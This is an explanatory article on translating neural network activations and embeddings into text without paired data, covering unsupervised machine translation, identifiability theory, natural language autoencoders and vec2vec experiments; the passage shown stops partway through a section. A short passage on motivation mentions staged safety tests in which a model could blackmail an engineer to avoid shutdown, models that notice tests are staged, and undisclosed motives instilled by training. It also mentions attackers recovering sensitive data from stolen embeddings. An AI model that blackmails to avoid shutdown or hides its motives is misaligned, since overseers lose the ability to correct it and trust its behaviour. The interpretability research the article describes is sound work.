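# Unsupervised translation between neural networks and natural language

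## What it means to translate a network without paired examples

Unsupervised translation between neural networks and natural language is the attempt to turn the numbers inside a trained network into readable text, or text into such numbers. It is called unsupervised because the training includes no examples that show which numbers belong with which text. The idea comes from machine translation, where several groups in 2017 and 2018 built systems that translated between French and English without any translated sentences to learn from. Researchers have since tried to do the same with a network's internal numbers in place of one of the two languages.

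### The numbers inside a language model

Suppose a language model has to predict what comes after "The cat sat on the". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, here five of them. It then looks up a vector for each token, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. The five vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Part of this computation mixes positions, so the vector at "sat" can take in information from "cat". Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final "the" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "mat" or "floor" should score near the top.

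The weights are the numbers the network learned in training: the entries of the lookup table and the multipliers inside each layer. They stay fixed while the network runs, so the same weights process every input. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and position for a particular input, such as the residual stream at the final "the" after the twentieth layer. Replacing "cat" with "judge" in the input changes that vector.

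Other models convert a whole text or image into a single vector, called an embedding, so that a search program can find texts of similar meaning by looking for nearby vectors. The models studied in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produce embeddings of 512 to 2,560 numbers. Two such models usually put the same text at unrelated points because each has learned its own arrangement.

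### Why no dictionary exists

A translator learns most easily from paired data, in which each item comes with its translation. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) defines unpaired data as two separate collections with no information about which item in one matches which item in the other.

A sentence does not describe the activation it produces in a language model, so saving the two together does not give a paired example for translation. The activation may have lost half of what the sentence contains, and it may hold things that the sentence never mentions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line has a man seeing a carrot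 and ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the method's description of the activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction, and the rhyme changed to match in roughly half of the attempts. So the activation held something about the coming rhyme that a list of input sentences would never have revealed.

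Nobody could have written the correct description of that vector in advance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, concedes that a description cannot be checked directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Even a description that looks absurd is hard to refute. Suppose it mentions dogs and the text is a baking recipe. The claim is wrong about the text, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, declines to call it false of the underlying computation, since the possibility remains open that the network computed something to do with dogs. The missing dictionary is therefore unlike a missing Basque–German one, which a bilingual person could sit down and write. (For weights the trouble is worse still, as many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function.)

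### Translating between languages without translated text

Machine translation faced a milder form of this problem. Systems of the 2010s learned from parallel corpora, which are large collections of sentences with their translations. Most pairs of languages have little or no parallel text, but plenty of text in each language separately. Earlier researchers had treated the foreign language as a cipher for English and tried to break it, but they succeeded only on short or very simple sentences. The methods of 2017 and 2018 had three steps.

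The first step is a rough alignment of words. A program can learn a vector for each word from text in one language alone, by placing words that occur in similar contexts close together. These vectors form clouds of points that have much the same shape in different languages. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) explain that this is because all languages refer to the same physical world, so "cat" will be near "dog" and far from "machine" in any language. If the shapes match, it should be possible to rotate one cloud onto the other and build a dictionary by pairing the words that line up.

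Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, showed how to find that turn. They looked for a matrix $W$ that maps the vectors of the source language into the space of the target language. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell mapped source vectors from genuine target vectors, while training adjusted $W$ to make the discriminator fail. That gave a crude fit, better for common words than for rare ones. They then took the most frequent words and kept only the mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each word is the other's closest match. Treating these as a provisional dictionary, with the source vectors as the columns of $X$ and their presumed translations as the columns of $Y$, they solved

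$$W^* = \arg\min_{W \in O_d} \|WX - Y\|_F = UV^\top, \qquad U\Sigma V^\top = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^\top).$$

Here $O_d$ is the set of orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a space without stretching it, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the solution directly. Because these matrices preserve every distance within the source language, the fit cannot improve by distorting that side. The method also used a similarity measure that corrects for "hub" words, which lie close to almost every other word. On English to Italian, it picked the right translation for 66.2% of test words, compared with 63.7% for the best method trained on a real dictionary.

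Translating word by word with a dictionary turns the French for "a woman with pink hair dressed in black" into "a woman at hair roses dressed in black". So the second step is to teach the system, for each language separately, what proper sentences look like. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, damaged sentences by dropping a tenth of the words and shuffling the rest over short distances, then trained a network to restore the originals. Without the damage, the network would learn to copy its input word for word, and would copy gibberish just as well. Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, described nearly the same method in the same month, but damaged sentences by swapping neighbouring words. Both systems used a single encoder for both languages, to push French and English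 sentences with the same meaning towards the same internal representation.

Back-translation, the third step, manufactures the missing pairs. Take a genuine English sentence and let the current, bad English-to-French system translate it. The result is poor French beside perfect English. Now train the French-to-English system to recover the English sentence from the poor French. The input is faulty, but the target is always a real sentence that a person wrote, so the system learns to produce good English from clumsy French. Do the same in the other direction, and repeat with the improved systems. In the notation of Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, where $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ a target sentence, and $v^*(x)$ and $u^*(y)$ are the system's own translations of them, training minimizes

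$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[-\log P_{s\to t}(y \mid u^*(y))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log P_{t\to s}(x \mid v^*(x))\right].$$

By the third round, the translation of the example included the woman's pink hair. Researchers usually measure such progress with BLEU, which scores the output's overlap with a human translation out of 100. On French photo captions, the 2017 system by Lample and colleagues improved from 16.8 for the word-by-word version to 32.1 after three rounds. On news text it scored only 14.3, while the same network trained on real pairs scored 26.1. A year later, Lample and colleagues applied the three steps to an older, phrase-based kind of translation system and raised its score on French-to-English news from 17.5 to 27.2, about what the same kind of system achieves when trained on 100,000 translated sentences. The Russian-to-English score stayed at 16.6.

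These are good results for systems that had seen no translations, but they depended heavily on how the systems were initialized. The 2017 system could use the inferred dictionary as ready-made word vectors and as the source of the first crude translations. When it used the dictionary for neither, its French-to-English score on captions after one round fell from 28.1 to 9.2. In the 2018 experiments, too, further rounds of back-translation only partly made up for a poor first alignment.

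### The round trip as a substitute for pairs

Back-translation is one use of a more general requirement, cycle consistency, which is that translating an item there and back should return the item one started with. For a translator $G$ from $X$ to $Y$ and a translator $F$ from $Y$ to $X$, it demands

$$F(G(x)) \approx x \quad\text{and}\quad G(F(y)) \approx y.$$

Zhu and colleagues popularized cycle consistency by turning horses into zebras and photographs into Monet-style paintings. They needed it because a discriminator compares only whole collections. A network could map each horse photograph to a random zebra picture, and the outputs would still look like a collection of zebra pictures. Requiring the reverse mapping to recover the original horse rules out many such mappings, but a wrong pairing can survive if the reverse mapping undoes it.

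Round-trip translation can also measure translation quality. Lample and colleagues had no translated sentences for deciding when to stop training, so they translated sentences into the other language and back and scored the results against the originals. These scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with actual translation quality, but the correlation fell to 0.75 when they used the scores to choose between different settings of the system. They could calculate these correlations only because they had held back reference translations between French and English for testing, and nobody has reference translations of activations.

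### Two ways of carrying the idea over to networks

One way is to match the shapes of the two vector spaces, as with the word vectors. In 2020, VanRullen and Kanai proposed linking separately trained networks, for vision, language or movement, through a shared space that learns to translate among them by cycle consistency. Jha and colleagues similarly learned a mapping between the text embeddings of two models, each run on a different set of texts, using discriminators, round trips and a term that preserves the similarities between vectors. However, this mapping produces another vector, not words. *My tentative interpretability research agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that its plan for matching two networks need not yield a translation into human terms either. Getting words requires mapping into a space that already has a decoder.

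The other way is to train a round trip through text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training scores the description by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, because there is no correct description to compare it with.

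Much of this comes from machine translation, including the need for a reasonable starting point. Before the round-trip training begins, both models train on activations paired with another language model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The method therefore still uses some pairs, but each summary is only a first guess at what the activation holds, much as the word-by-word dictionary gave a first guess at a translation.

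The success of unsupervised translation between French and English is weaker support for translating activations into English than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the 2017 systems could start by matching French words to English words, but an activation is a single vector with no marked parts to match to the words of a description. Second, the translation systems had millions of real sentences in each language, and any of them could start a round trip or serve as a standard for what output in that language should look like. Activations and ordinary English are both available without limit, but there is no corpus of true descriptions of activations, so the cycle can start from a real item only on the activation side. When Zhu and colleagues tried a cycle in a single direction on images, they found that it did not constrain the mapping enough. A single cycle may still work with text,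 because the verbalizer starts out as a fluent language model and has far less freedom than an image network trained from scratch.

### Existing ways of reading activations

One tool researchers already had is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether the text is in French. It needs labelled examples of that property and cannot detect any other.

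A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into a weighted sum of a few directions, which it learns without labels. Someone must then work out what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the set of directions can also have unpredictable gaps.

Labelled readers are language models trained to answer questions about an activation in plain words. The best-known kind is the activation oracle. Researchers must train these models on questions whose answers they already know, for instance from the prompt that produced the activation. They can only hope that the skill carries over to questions whose answers they do not know.

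### Why people want such translations

The strongest demand for such translation comes from safety testing. Developers put a model into staged situations, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and watch what it does. A model may behave well only because it has worked out that the scene is staged, and Anthropic reports that its recent models sometimes write down this suspicion. When a model doesn't mention it, developers cannot tell from the transcript whether the model suspected anything. A reliable description of its activations could show them, and could also help an auditor look for a motive that training has instilled and the model does not disclose. Such descriptions can also help with ordinary debugging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic, and descriptions of its activations led the developers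 to faulty training data. Translation could also help attackers. Jha and colleagues warn that someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them into the space of a known model and recover sensitive information about the underlying documents, without access to those documents or to the model that made the embeddings.

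## When unpaired data can determine a translation

Suppose a French word list and an English word list each contain four equally common words, with no record of which word translates which. If we pair each French word with a different English word at random, translating any word into the other language and back returns the original word, and each English word appears exactly as often as it should. The random matching therefore passes both tests that Zhu and colleagues applied to images, the cycle test and the comparison of whole collections.

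Four words allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such matchings. One is right, and nine get every word wrong. Ten words allow more than 3.6 million. All of these matchings score perfectly on the two tests, so training on the tests cannot choose among them. The identification problem is whether unpaired data, however plentiful, can single out the right translator. Fu, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Geometry-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping*, describe the problem in terms of probability: two separate collections show how common each item is on its own side, but infinitely many ways of pairing the two sides are consistent with those frequencies.

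### Symmetries in the data

Unequal frequencies would help. If the four French words made up 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the text, and their translations did too, only one matching would get the frequencies right. But Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove that two equally likely items are enough to bring the ambiguity back, and that data with any continuous variation always have it. (CycleGAN is the horse-to-zebra method of Zhu and colleagues.)

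Their argument is short. Let $G$ translate from $X$ to $Y$ and $F$ translate back, both perfectly by the two tests. Let $\varphi$ be a symmetry of $X$, meaning an invertible way of shuffling its items that leaves the overall distribution unchanged. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$, one such shuffle replaces each $x$ by $2\mu - x$. Now shuffle before translating, and unshuffle after coming back:

$$\varphi^{-1}(F(G(\varphi(x)))) = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x)) = x.$$

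The round trip still works, and the outputs still have the right distribution because $\varphi$ leaves the distribution of $G$'s inputs unchanged. So $G \circ \varphi$ is another perfect translator, and it disagrees with $G$. Conversely, any two perfect translators differ by exactly one symmetry. There are therefore as many perfect translators as symmetries in the data, and the two tests determine the translation only if the data have no symmetry other than the identity.

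A network can learn these wrong solutions in practice. Moriakov and colleagues trained the method to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. Both collections came from the same dataset, so the natural solution was to leave every digit unchanged. The network tended to permute the digits instead, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

Horses usually become zebras in the same pose, and Moriakov and colleagues suspect that this is largely due to the network's architecture, since the training loss does little to ensure it. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) similarly finds that such methods tend to learn mappings that change the input as little as possible. A small change to a horse photograph happens to preserve its content. One can also add an explicit penalty for altering the image, although in tests on medical scans by Moriakov and colleagues, a heavier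 penalty did not always make the translations more accurate. Neither the tendency towards small changes nor the penalty carries over to activations and English, because an activation and a sentence are in different spaces, and "as little change as possible" has no meaning between them.

### Structure that singles out one matching

Distances between items are the simplest extra structure. Suppose the source has three items, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the distances are 1 between $a$ and $b$, 2 between $b$ and $c$, and 2.5 between $a$ and $c$. The target has three items with the same distances. If translation preserves distance, only one matching is possible. The target item that is 1 from one item and 2 from the other must correspond to $b$, and its distances to those two items show which is $a$ and which is $c$. If the distances are instead 1, 2 and 2, the two items that are 1 apart are both 2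 from the third, so swapping them changes no distance and two matchings are possible.

DistanceGAN, as Fu and colleagues describe it, uses a looser form of this idea. It requires $d(x_i, x_j) \approx a \cdot d(G(x_i), G(x_j)) + b$ for constants $a$ and $b$, so the target may have a different scale. The rotation that Conneau and colleagues fitted to word vectors is stricter because it preserves every distance.

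Matching by distance can fail in two ways. First, the cloud of points may be too regular. A perfectly round cloud looks the same after any rotation, and rotations preserve all distances, so the distances cannot determine which rotation is correct. Second, the true translation may not preserve distance. Suppose the distances 2 and 2.5 are exchanged among the true counterparts of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Only one matching would still fit the distances, but it would swap $a$ and $b$. A unique matching can therefore be wrong, and the error would not be detectable from the unpaired data.

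A few known pairs can replace some of this structure. In the four-word example, one known pair still leaves six matchings. But *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single pair suffices if the true mapping is sparse. Each item is a list of numbers, and sparse means roughly that each input number affects only some of the output numbers. More exactly, for each input number there must be a group of output numbers for which it is the only input that affects all of them. Among the invertible mappings that match the two distributions and get the known pair right, the learner then looks for the one with the fewest influences of inputs on outputs.

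The proof removes the wrong mappings in stages. Sparsity leaves only mappings that reorder the input numbers and rescale each one separately. Matching the distributions cuts these to a finite number. The known pair eliminates the rest, because each remaining wrong mapping matches the true one only on a set of inputs that has probability zero of containing a randomly drawn input. For the bell curve, reversing the values leaves only the mean in place, so a known pair at any other point rules out the reversal. In practice, the researchers suggest using up to ten pairs for images of 128 by 128 pixels. An earlier method needed no pairs, but it required a label on every item, such as its category, so that it could match the two sides one category at a time.

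This result is encouraging for problems where one true pair is available. But nobody can confidently match even one activation with its correct translation, and a sentence is not a list of numbers whose influences can be counted.

### A theory of translation from whales

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask how much structure is enough for unsupervised translation when the two languages share neither grammar nor subject matter. Their motivating case is sperm whale communication. They define a translator's error as the share of source texts on which it differs from a hypothetical ground-truth translator $f_\star$, which they picture as a mermaid fluent in both languages.

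In place of an English corpus that resembles translated whale, the learner gets a prior $\rho$, a measure of how plausible each English text is as a translation. It has $m$ source texts $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a set $\Theta$ of candidate translators $f_\theta$. It picks the candidate whose outputs are the most plausible taken together, which is the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}.$$

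The theory assumes that every candidate translator is one-to-one, so no two source texts share a translation. It also assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates and, in the basic version, that the prior gives each of that translator's outputs a nonzero probability.

Unpaired data can expose a wrong translator if its errors eventually produce nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a translator that renders "reef" as "ocean basin". The result is plausible in a single sentence, but when the next sentence placed sea turtles there, the language model they used as a prior assigned the passage a much lower probability. The translator could mistranslate the turtles as well, but it would then have to keep changing other words to remain plausible. If swapping "left" and "right" throughout leaves every text plausible, no amount of source text will reveal the swap. Their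 general theorem bounds the learner's error by that of the worst translator whose outputs are rarely impossible. As the amount of data grows, the allowed rate of impossible outputs approaches zero, leaving only errors like the left–right swap.

To get actual rates they need a model of the languages. In one, which they call common nonsense, the laws of nature rule out a random fraction $\alpha$ of all texts in both languages ("I died 3 times tomorrow"). If the source language has $|T|$ texts, then with probability of at least 99% the chosen translator $\hat\theta$ satisfies

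$$\mathrm{err}(\hat\theta) = O\!\left(\frac{\log|\Theta|}{\alpha \, \min(m, |T|)}\right).$$

The logarithm of $|\Theta|$ is the number of bits it takes to specify one candidate, so the error is small when the translator is simple compared with the language and the two languages share enough nonsense. Suppose there are a million wrong candidates, each of which mistranslates every text, and a tenth of all texts are nonsense. Each source text then rules out any given wrong candidate with probability 0.1. After 200 texts, the expected number of wrong candidates left is a million times $0.9^{200}$, or about 0.0007. A candidate that mistranslates only one text in a hundred takes a hundred times as many texts to rule out. A nearly matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better.

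The other model gives language some structure. Each text states a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which, and a translator must map words consistently. Suppose the only Welsh sentence with a repeated noun is "bwytaodd siarc siarc", and the only such English sentence has sharks eating sharks. Then "siarc" is probably "shark", and its neighbours in other sentences follow from there. With $n$ English words, $r$ Welsh words, an average of $d$ relations per word and a degree of agreement $\alpha$ between the two sets of facts, the error is, up to a constant factor, at most

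$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\log n}{\alpha d} + \sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}\right).$$

More text shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks when the language expresses more relations. The theory's least obvious result is therefore that a richer language is easier to translate.

If the two languages have enough in common, the learner needs about as much text as it would if it were given translations. But the bounds assume a learner that can compare all the candidate translators, and they don't provide a way to do this with a practical amount of computation. The experiments confirm the trends on artificial languages small enough for brute force, with ten words in one model and 100,000 candidate translators in the other.

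### Whether activations and English meet the conditions

The theory fits activations badly. A whale presumably means something by its calls, but it is less clear that an activation has one correct description. The theory can treat rewordings as equivalent because it allows graded measures of error, but it still requires that there be a fact about which descriptions are right.

The one-to-one condition fails outright. A vector of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes 64,000 bits. A description of a hundred words from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 1,700, so very many activations must share each description. Goldwasser and colleagues do sketch a version for translations that lose information. It adds a probabilistic back-translator $\phi_\theta$ and minimizes

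$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[-\log \rho(f_\theta(x_i)) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \phi_\theta(x_i \mid f_\theta(x_i))\right].$$

This looks much like a natural language autoencoder, with the verbalizer as $f_\theta$ and the reconstructor as $\phi_\theta$. The constant $\lambda$ balances the plausibility of the description against how well the activation can be recovered from it. If $\lambda$ is very large, the best translator outputs "Hello" for every input, and if it is very small, only perfect recovery counts. The paper proves no bound for this version and notes that the trade-off makes success hard even to define.

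The common-nonsense bound also depends on how simple the translator is. A verbalizer with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits to specify, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound would need several trillion activations to guarantee any accuracy. This count is crude, because training would never reach most settings of those parameters, and Goldwasser and colleagues outline a way to count only the translators that a learner could reach. The bound therefore doesn't rule out translating activations, but it gives no assurance that translation would work.

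The prior is probably the most serious difficulty. For whales, one can build a fair prior by prompting a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues found that GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to a sentence about eating a giant cheeseburger than to one about eating a giant squid. With "A sperm whale said:" in front, the squid sentence became several thousand times likelier than the other. For activations, nobody knows what would count as a nonsensical description. "This text is about dogs" and "this text is about baking" are equally sensible, so a verbalizer could confuse them without producing nonsense, at least within a single description. Comparing descriptions of neighbouring positions in the same text, or comparing them with the text itself, would catch some errors. But a prior that relies on the visible text will assign the lowest probability to descriptions of things the text does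 not show, such as a concealed motive, which are the things an auditor most wants to read about.

### A model that knows the translation but does not give it

The discussion so far concerns whether unpaired data contain enough information to determine a translation. An argument from research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, assumes that they do. Suppose a language model trains on plenty of English and Klingon, with no translations and no bilingual speakers, and becomes fluent in both. In some sense, it then has the information needed to translate the Klingon. The problem is how to train it to tell us what the Klingon means.

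Rewarding the answers that human judges prefer doesn't work, because the judges know no Klingon. Having two models debate in front of a judge doesn't obviously help either. If one claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims it means "minor success", the evidence is spread across many phrases that each favor one meaning only slightly, and to weigh any one phrase the models must first agree about the other words in it. Existing methods of unsupervised translation do give a training signal, but it rewards producing a translation, whereas an honest answer might be that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog. There is also no particular reason to expect these methods to draw out everything the model understands.

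The argument comes with a tentative remedy. Train a helper model to explain Klingon phrases to a person, who uses the explanations to predict the next Klingon word. Reward the helper when the predictions are good, then use it to judge proposed translations. One objection is that the helper could simply name the next word. Or, if the next item in a list is a pineapple, it could claim that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The prediction would be right and the explanation false. Keeping a person in the loop gives some protection, because many false explanations would lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't reward truth as such. The remedy therefore needs a prior that favours helpers which mostly just explain what words mean, and nobody has a credible way to specify one. (The reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder has a similar weakness.)

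Other replies involve trying to extract the translation more directly. One is to have the model complete the sentence "researchers analysed this phrase and concluded that it means". A good predictor would give the conclusion human researchers would have reached, which may capture less than the model has learned about the phrase. Adding each round of new translations to the training text might improve later translations. Another reply is to have two models each write a whole dictionary and have a judge decide which is more useful on a random passage. But dictionaries capture only part of a language, and the natural measure of usefulness is again whether the reader can predict the next word.

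The reply closest to existing practice starts from an English passage whose first half already has a Klingon translation. A translator renders the second half, and its score depends on how probable the result is as a continuation under the fluent model. This could well produce a decent translator from very little translated text. But it is essentially the learner of Goldwasser and colleagues with the fluent model as the prior, so it also misses errors that always sound natural. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly normal.

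I think the argument is right about the gap between knowing and telling, and it applies to activations with more force than to Klingon.

 A Klingon speaker could at least turn up one day and mark the answers.

### Two proposals for joining networks

Both of the following proposals translate between networks, and each needs the kind of structure that broke the tie in the three-item example.

VanRullen and Kanai proposed joining separately trained networks through a shared space. Attention selects which network's current vector enters the space, where it is translated into the formats of all the other networks. The space has about as many dimensions as one of the networks, or somewhat more, but far fewer than all of them combined, so it has to be selective. Training by cycle consistency is meant to connect even networks whose data never occur together. For instance, video games don't come with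 smells, yet people can tell when a player's situation would smell bad.

The cycle alone cannot establish such a link, as the 24 matchings show. VanRullen and Kanai also assume that the spaces have a similar shape, as the word vectors of different languages do. This similarity is much less obvious for smells and game states, which may share few distinctions. Their proposal is a roadmap without experiments. They recommend adding paired data wherever it exists, such as the sight of an animal together with its sound.

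The other proposal matches the spaces of two autoencoders, networks that compress data into a small internal space and rebuild the data from it. The autoencoders are designed so that one can calculate how densely the data fill each region of that space. If one keeps only the regions above a density threshold and gradually raises the threshold, a single region splits into separate clumps, which split into smaller ones, and the splits form a tree. For pictures of animals, one branch might divide into cats and dogs. If both networks produce the same tree, one can pair the branches and work out a transformation between the spaces from the paired clumps. If that transformation is linear apart from a shift, the centres of $k+1$ clumps in general position are enough to determine it in $k$ dimensions.

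This works only if the tree comes from the data. Making the density calculable usually means forcing the internal space towards a distribution chosen in advance, which can impose structure that the data doesn't have. The proposal describes this as its greatest uncertainty. The tree must also be large and irregular, because two branches that split in the same way can be swapped, just like the two items at equal distances. Finally, the two networks must have learned to divide the world in the same way, which only experiments on trained networks can establish.

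## Experiments that match vector spaces without pairs

Researchers can check a translation between two vector spaces if they know the correct pairs but don't give them to the method. Suppose two models have each turned the same 8,000 test passages into embeddings. The researchers train a translator on embeddings of other passages, using different passages for each model, and then translate the first model's test embeddings. A translation is correct if the nearest of the second model's 8,000 test embeddings comes from the same passage. Random guessing would get about one in 8,000 right.

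Bilingual dictionaries were an early test of this kind. The rotation that Conneau and colleagues fitted without pairs did well between English and Italian, which are related languages. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) cite later work by Marchisio, Duh and Koehn to warn that unsupervised translation can get much worse when the two languages are very dissimilar or the texts come from different domains. In their own trial run, a system trained on unpaired Chinese and English photo captions scored only 5.65 BLEU. It translated a Chinese caption about two zebras strolling through grassland as a herd of elephants walking across a green field. The system had only 30,000 Chinese captions to learn from, so the distance between the languages may not be the main cause of the low score.

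Passages are harder to match than words. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, points out that methods for matching words rely on clues such as word frequency and on a closed vocabulary in which most words have a counterpart. The number of possible passages is unlimited, and two collections may have none in common, so a method for matching passages cannot start by looking for exact counterparts.

### Translating between text embedding models

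Jha and colleagues call their method vec2vec. An input adapter $A_1$ takes a vector from the first model's space into a shared space, and $A_2$ does the same for the second model. Both routes then pass through a common backbone $T$. Output adapters $B_1$ and $B_2$ lead from there into the space of the first or the second model. All five parts are small neural networks. For a vector $x$ from the first model and a vector $y$ from the second, they combine into two translators and two reconstructions:

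$$\begin{aligned} F_1(x) &= B_2(T(A_1(x))), & R_1(x) &= B_1(T(A_1(x))), \\ F_2(y) &= B_1(T(A_2(y))), & R_2(y) &= B_2(T(A_2(y))). \end{aligned}$$

$F_1$ translates vectors from the first space to the second, and $R_1$ maps a vector into the shared space and then back to its original space.

Four discriminators push the translations to look right as a collection. Two of them try to tell translated vectors from genuine vectors of the target model. The other two work inside the shared space, where vectors from both models should become indistinguishable. Since discriminators cannot tell whether any particular vector went to the right place, the method adds three more terms. The reconstruction term makes sure that the shared space keeps the information in each vector:

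$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|R_1(x) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_y\|R_2(y) - y\|^2.$$

The cycle term is the usual round-trip requirement, measured in squared distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_y\|F_1(F_2(y)) - y\|^2.$$

The vector space preservation term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VSP}}$, compares the dot products of pairs of vectors before and after translation, to keep similar texts similar. It provides the kind of distance information that distinguished $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the three-item example. Training minimizes a weighted sum of all these terms, while the discriminators are trained to maximize their part of the sum.

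Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries and Wikipedia text. They tested it on new passages from the same dataset, in batches of 8,192. The table gives their results for five text embedding models, next to the accuracy of Dar's simpler method. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for translating from the first-named model to the second, and the other is for the reverse.

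| Models | Cosine similarity, vec2vec | Correct matches, vec2vec | Correct matches, no translation | Correct matches, mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, GTR | 0.80 / 0.81 | 99% / 99% | 0% | 99% / 100% |
| Granite, GTE | 0.87 / 0.75 | 95% / 95% | 0% | 98% / 99% |
| Granite, Stella | 0.79 / 0.80 | 98% / 98% | 0% | 99% / 99% |
| Granite, E5 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 98% / 99% | 0% | 99% / 99% |
| GTR, GTE | 0.87 / 0.75 | 93% / 91% | 0% | 98% / 98% |
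| GTR, Stella | 0.80 / 0.82 | 99% / 100% | 0% | 98% / 96% |
| GTR, E5 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 84% / 82% | 0% | 98% / 96% |
| GTE, Stella | 0.89 / 0.92 | 100% / 100% | 100% | 100% / 100% |
| GTE, E5 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 99% / 100% | 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Stella, E5 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

GTE, Stella and E5 all build on the same older language model, BERT, and their embeddings match almost perfectly without translation. The last three rows are therefore no evidence that vec2vec can find a hidden correspondence. The other seven pairs do test this, and vec2vec found between 82% and 100% of the matches. Jha and colleagues also tried optimal transport, which looks for the best overall assignment between two sets of points. They gave it the advantage of embeddings of the same texts on both sides, but it still got almost no matches right on these seven pairs.

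The cosine similarities are less impressive than they look. From Granite to GTE, vec2vec's translations had an average similarity of 0.87 to the correct vectors. Optimal transport reached 0.85 on the same pair while matching nothing. Dar explains that all the vectors from one model share a large common component, about 30 to 70% of a vector's length, so a vector near the average will look fairly similar to any target. (The introduction to the vec2vec paper claims similarities of up to 0.96, but its results for these models stop at 0.92.)

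Accuracy mostly held up on tweets but fell sharply on medical records, which are much less like Wikipedia. On the medical records, the translators found between 1% and 60% of the matches between models that do not share BERT. Accuracy from GTR to E5 fell from 84% to 1%. Results were also poor for CLIP, an embedding model that learned from images as well as text. Translations into CLIP's space were right at most 35% of the time, and those from GTE were almost never right.

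Training was also unstable. Jha and colleagues ran it fifteen times on a pair of unrelated models, with different random starting weights, and only three runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. For a related pair, fourteen did. Removing the cycle term, the preservation term or the discriminators in the shared space reduced GTE-to-GTR accuracy from 91% to zero. The published results come from the best of several runs. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) object to this because someone without known pairs cannot tell which run is best. When they averaged over runs on ten pairs of text models, 41% of the candidates were closer to vec2vec's translation than the correct vector was, compared with 50% by chance. The table therefore shows vec2vec's results when training goes well, and a user without known pairs should expect much worse.

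### A rotation is enough

Dar's mini-vec2vec searches for a single matrix, close to a rotation, that maps one space onto the other. It doesn't use discriminators or a neural network.

It first subtracts the average vector on each side, which removes the common component. It then sorts each side's embeddings into 20 clusters of similar texts, on the assumption that the same themes recur in both collections. The clusters have no labels, but each side has a table of similarities between its own cluster centres, $S^A$ and $S^B$. The method looks for the reordering $\pi$ of one side's clusters that makes the two tables agree best:

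$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

This is the three-item example on a larger scale. There are more than $10^{18}$ ways to order 20 clusters, so Dar uses an approximate search with 30 restarts.

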